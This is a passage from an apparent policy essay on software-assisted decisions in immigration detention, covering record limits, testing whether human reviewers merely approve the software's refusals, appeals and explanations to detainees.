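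These limits depend on who enforces them. Phone companies and ICE have already found new uses for old recordings, and a detention centre that sets its own limits can change them. An outside body with the power to inspect the record would help. Where no such body exists, the centre should keep a smaller record, covering only the permissions that remove a check.

### Human reviewers and appeals

A human reviewer adds little if he approves whatever the software suggests, which is easy to do when it recommends refusal and forty other requests are waiting. The EU's rules for high-risk AI will require designers to make human overseers aware of this tendency, but awareness may not prevent it.

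As with flagged calls, review works better if the reviewer records his own answer before he sees the software's, and if managers plant some test cases. If they plant 20 wrong refusals over several months and the reviewer overturns only four, he is probably missing most of the real mistakes too. Without this test, managers can't tell whether a low rate of overturned suggestions means that the software is good or that the reviewer isn't paying attention.

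This has limits too. Reviewers may be more careful when they suspect a test, and staff at an understaffed centre will be tempted to skip the first step. A reviewer may also share the software's mistakes, especially if it was trained on decisions by the reviewer's colleagues. Someone from outside the unit should therefore review a sample of the same cases.

Appeals should go to someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't rely on the same software. The answer has to come in time to be useful, so an appeal about Sunday's call needs an answer by Saturday. If staff want to withdraw a permission, it should stay in force during the appeal unless there is an immediate danger. The person in custody should be able to appeal aloud and in his own language, and to go to an independent body if he loses.

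A detainee can't appeal properly unless he knows why staff refused his request. For example, they could tell him that no officer can see the interview room on Sundays, and offer him Saturday afternoon instead. If a full explanation would expose an informant, staff should tell him that they are withholding part of the reason, and show the full reason to whoever hears the appeal.

Many people won't appeal, however good the process is. A detainee may fear that complaining will harm his immigration case, or may not write well enough to appeal. A supervisor should therefore reconsider a random sample of refusals every month, without waiting for complaints.
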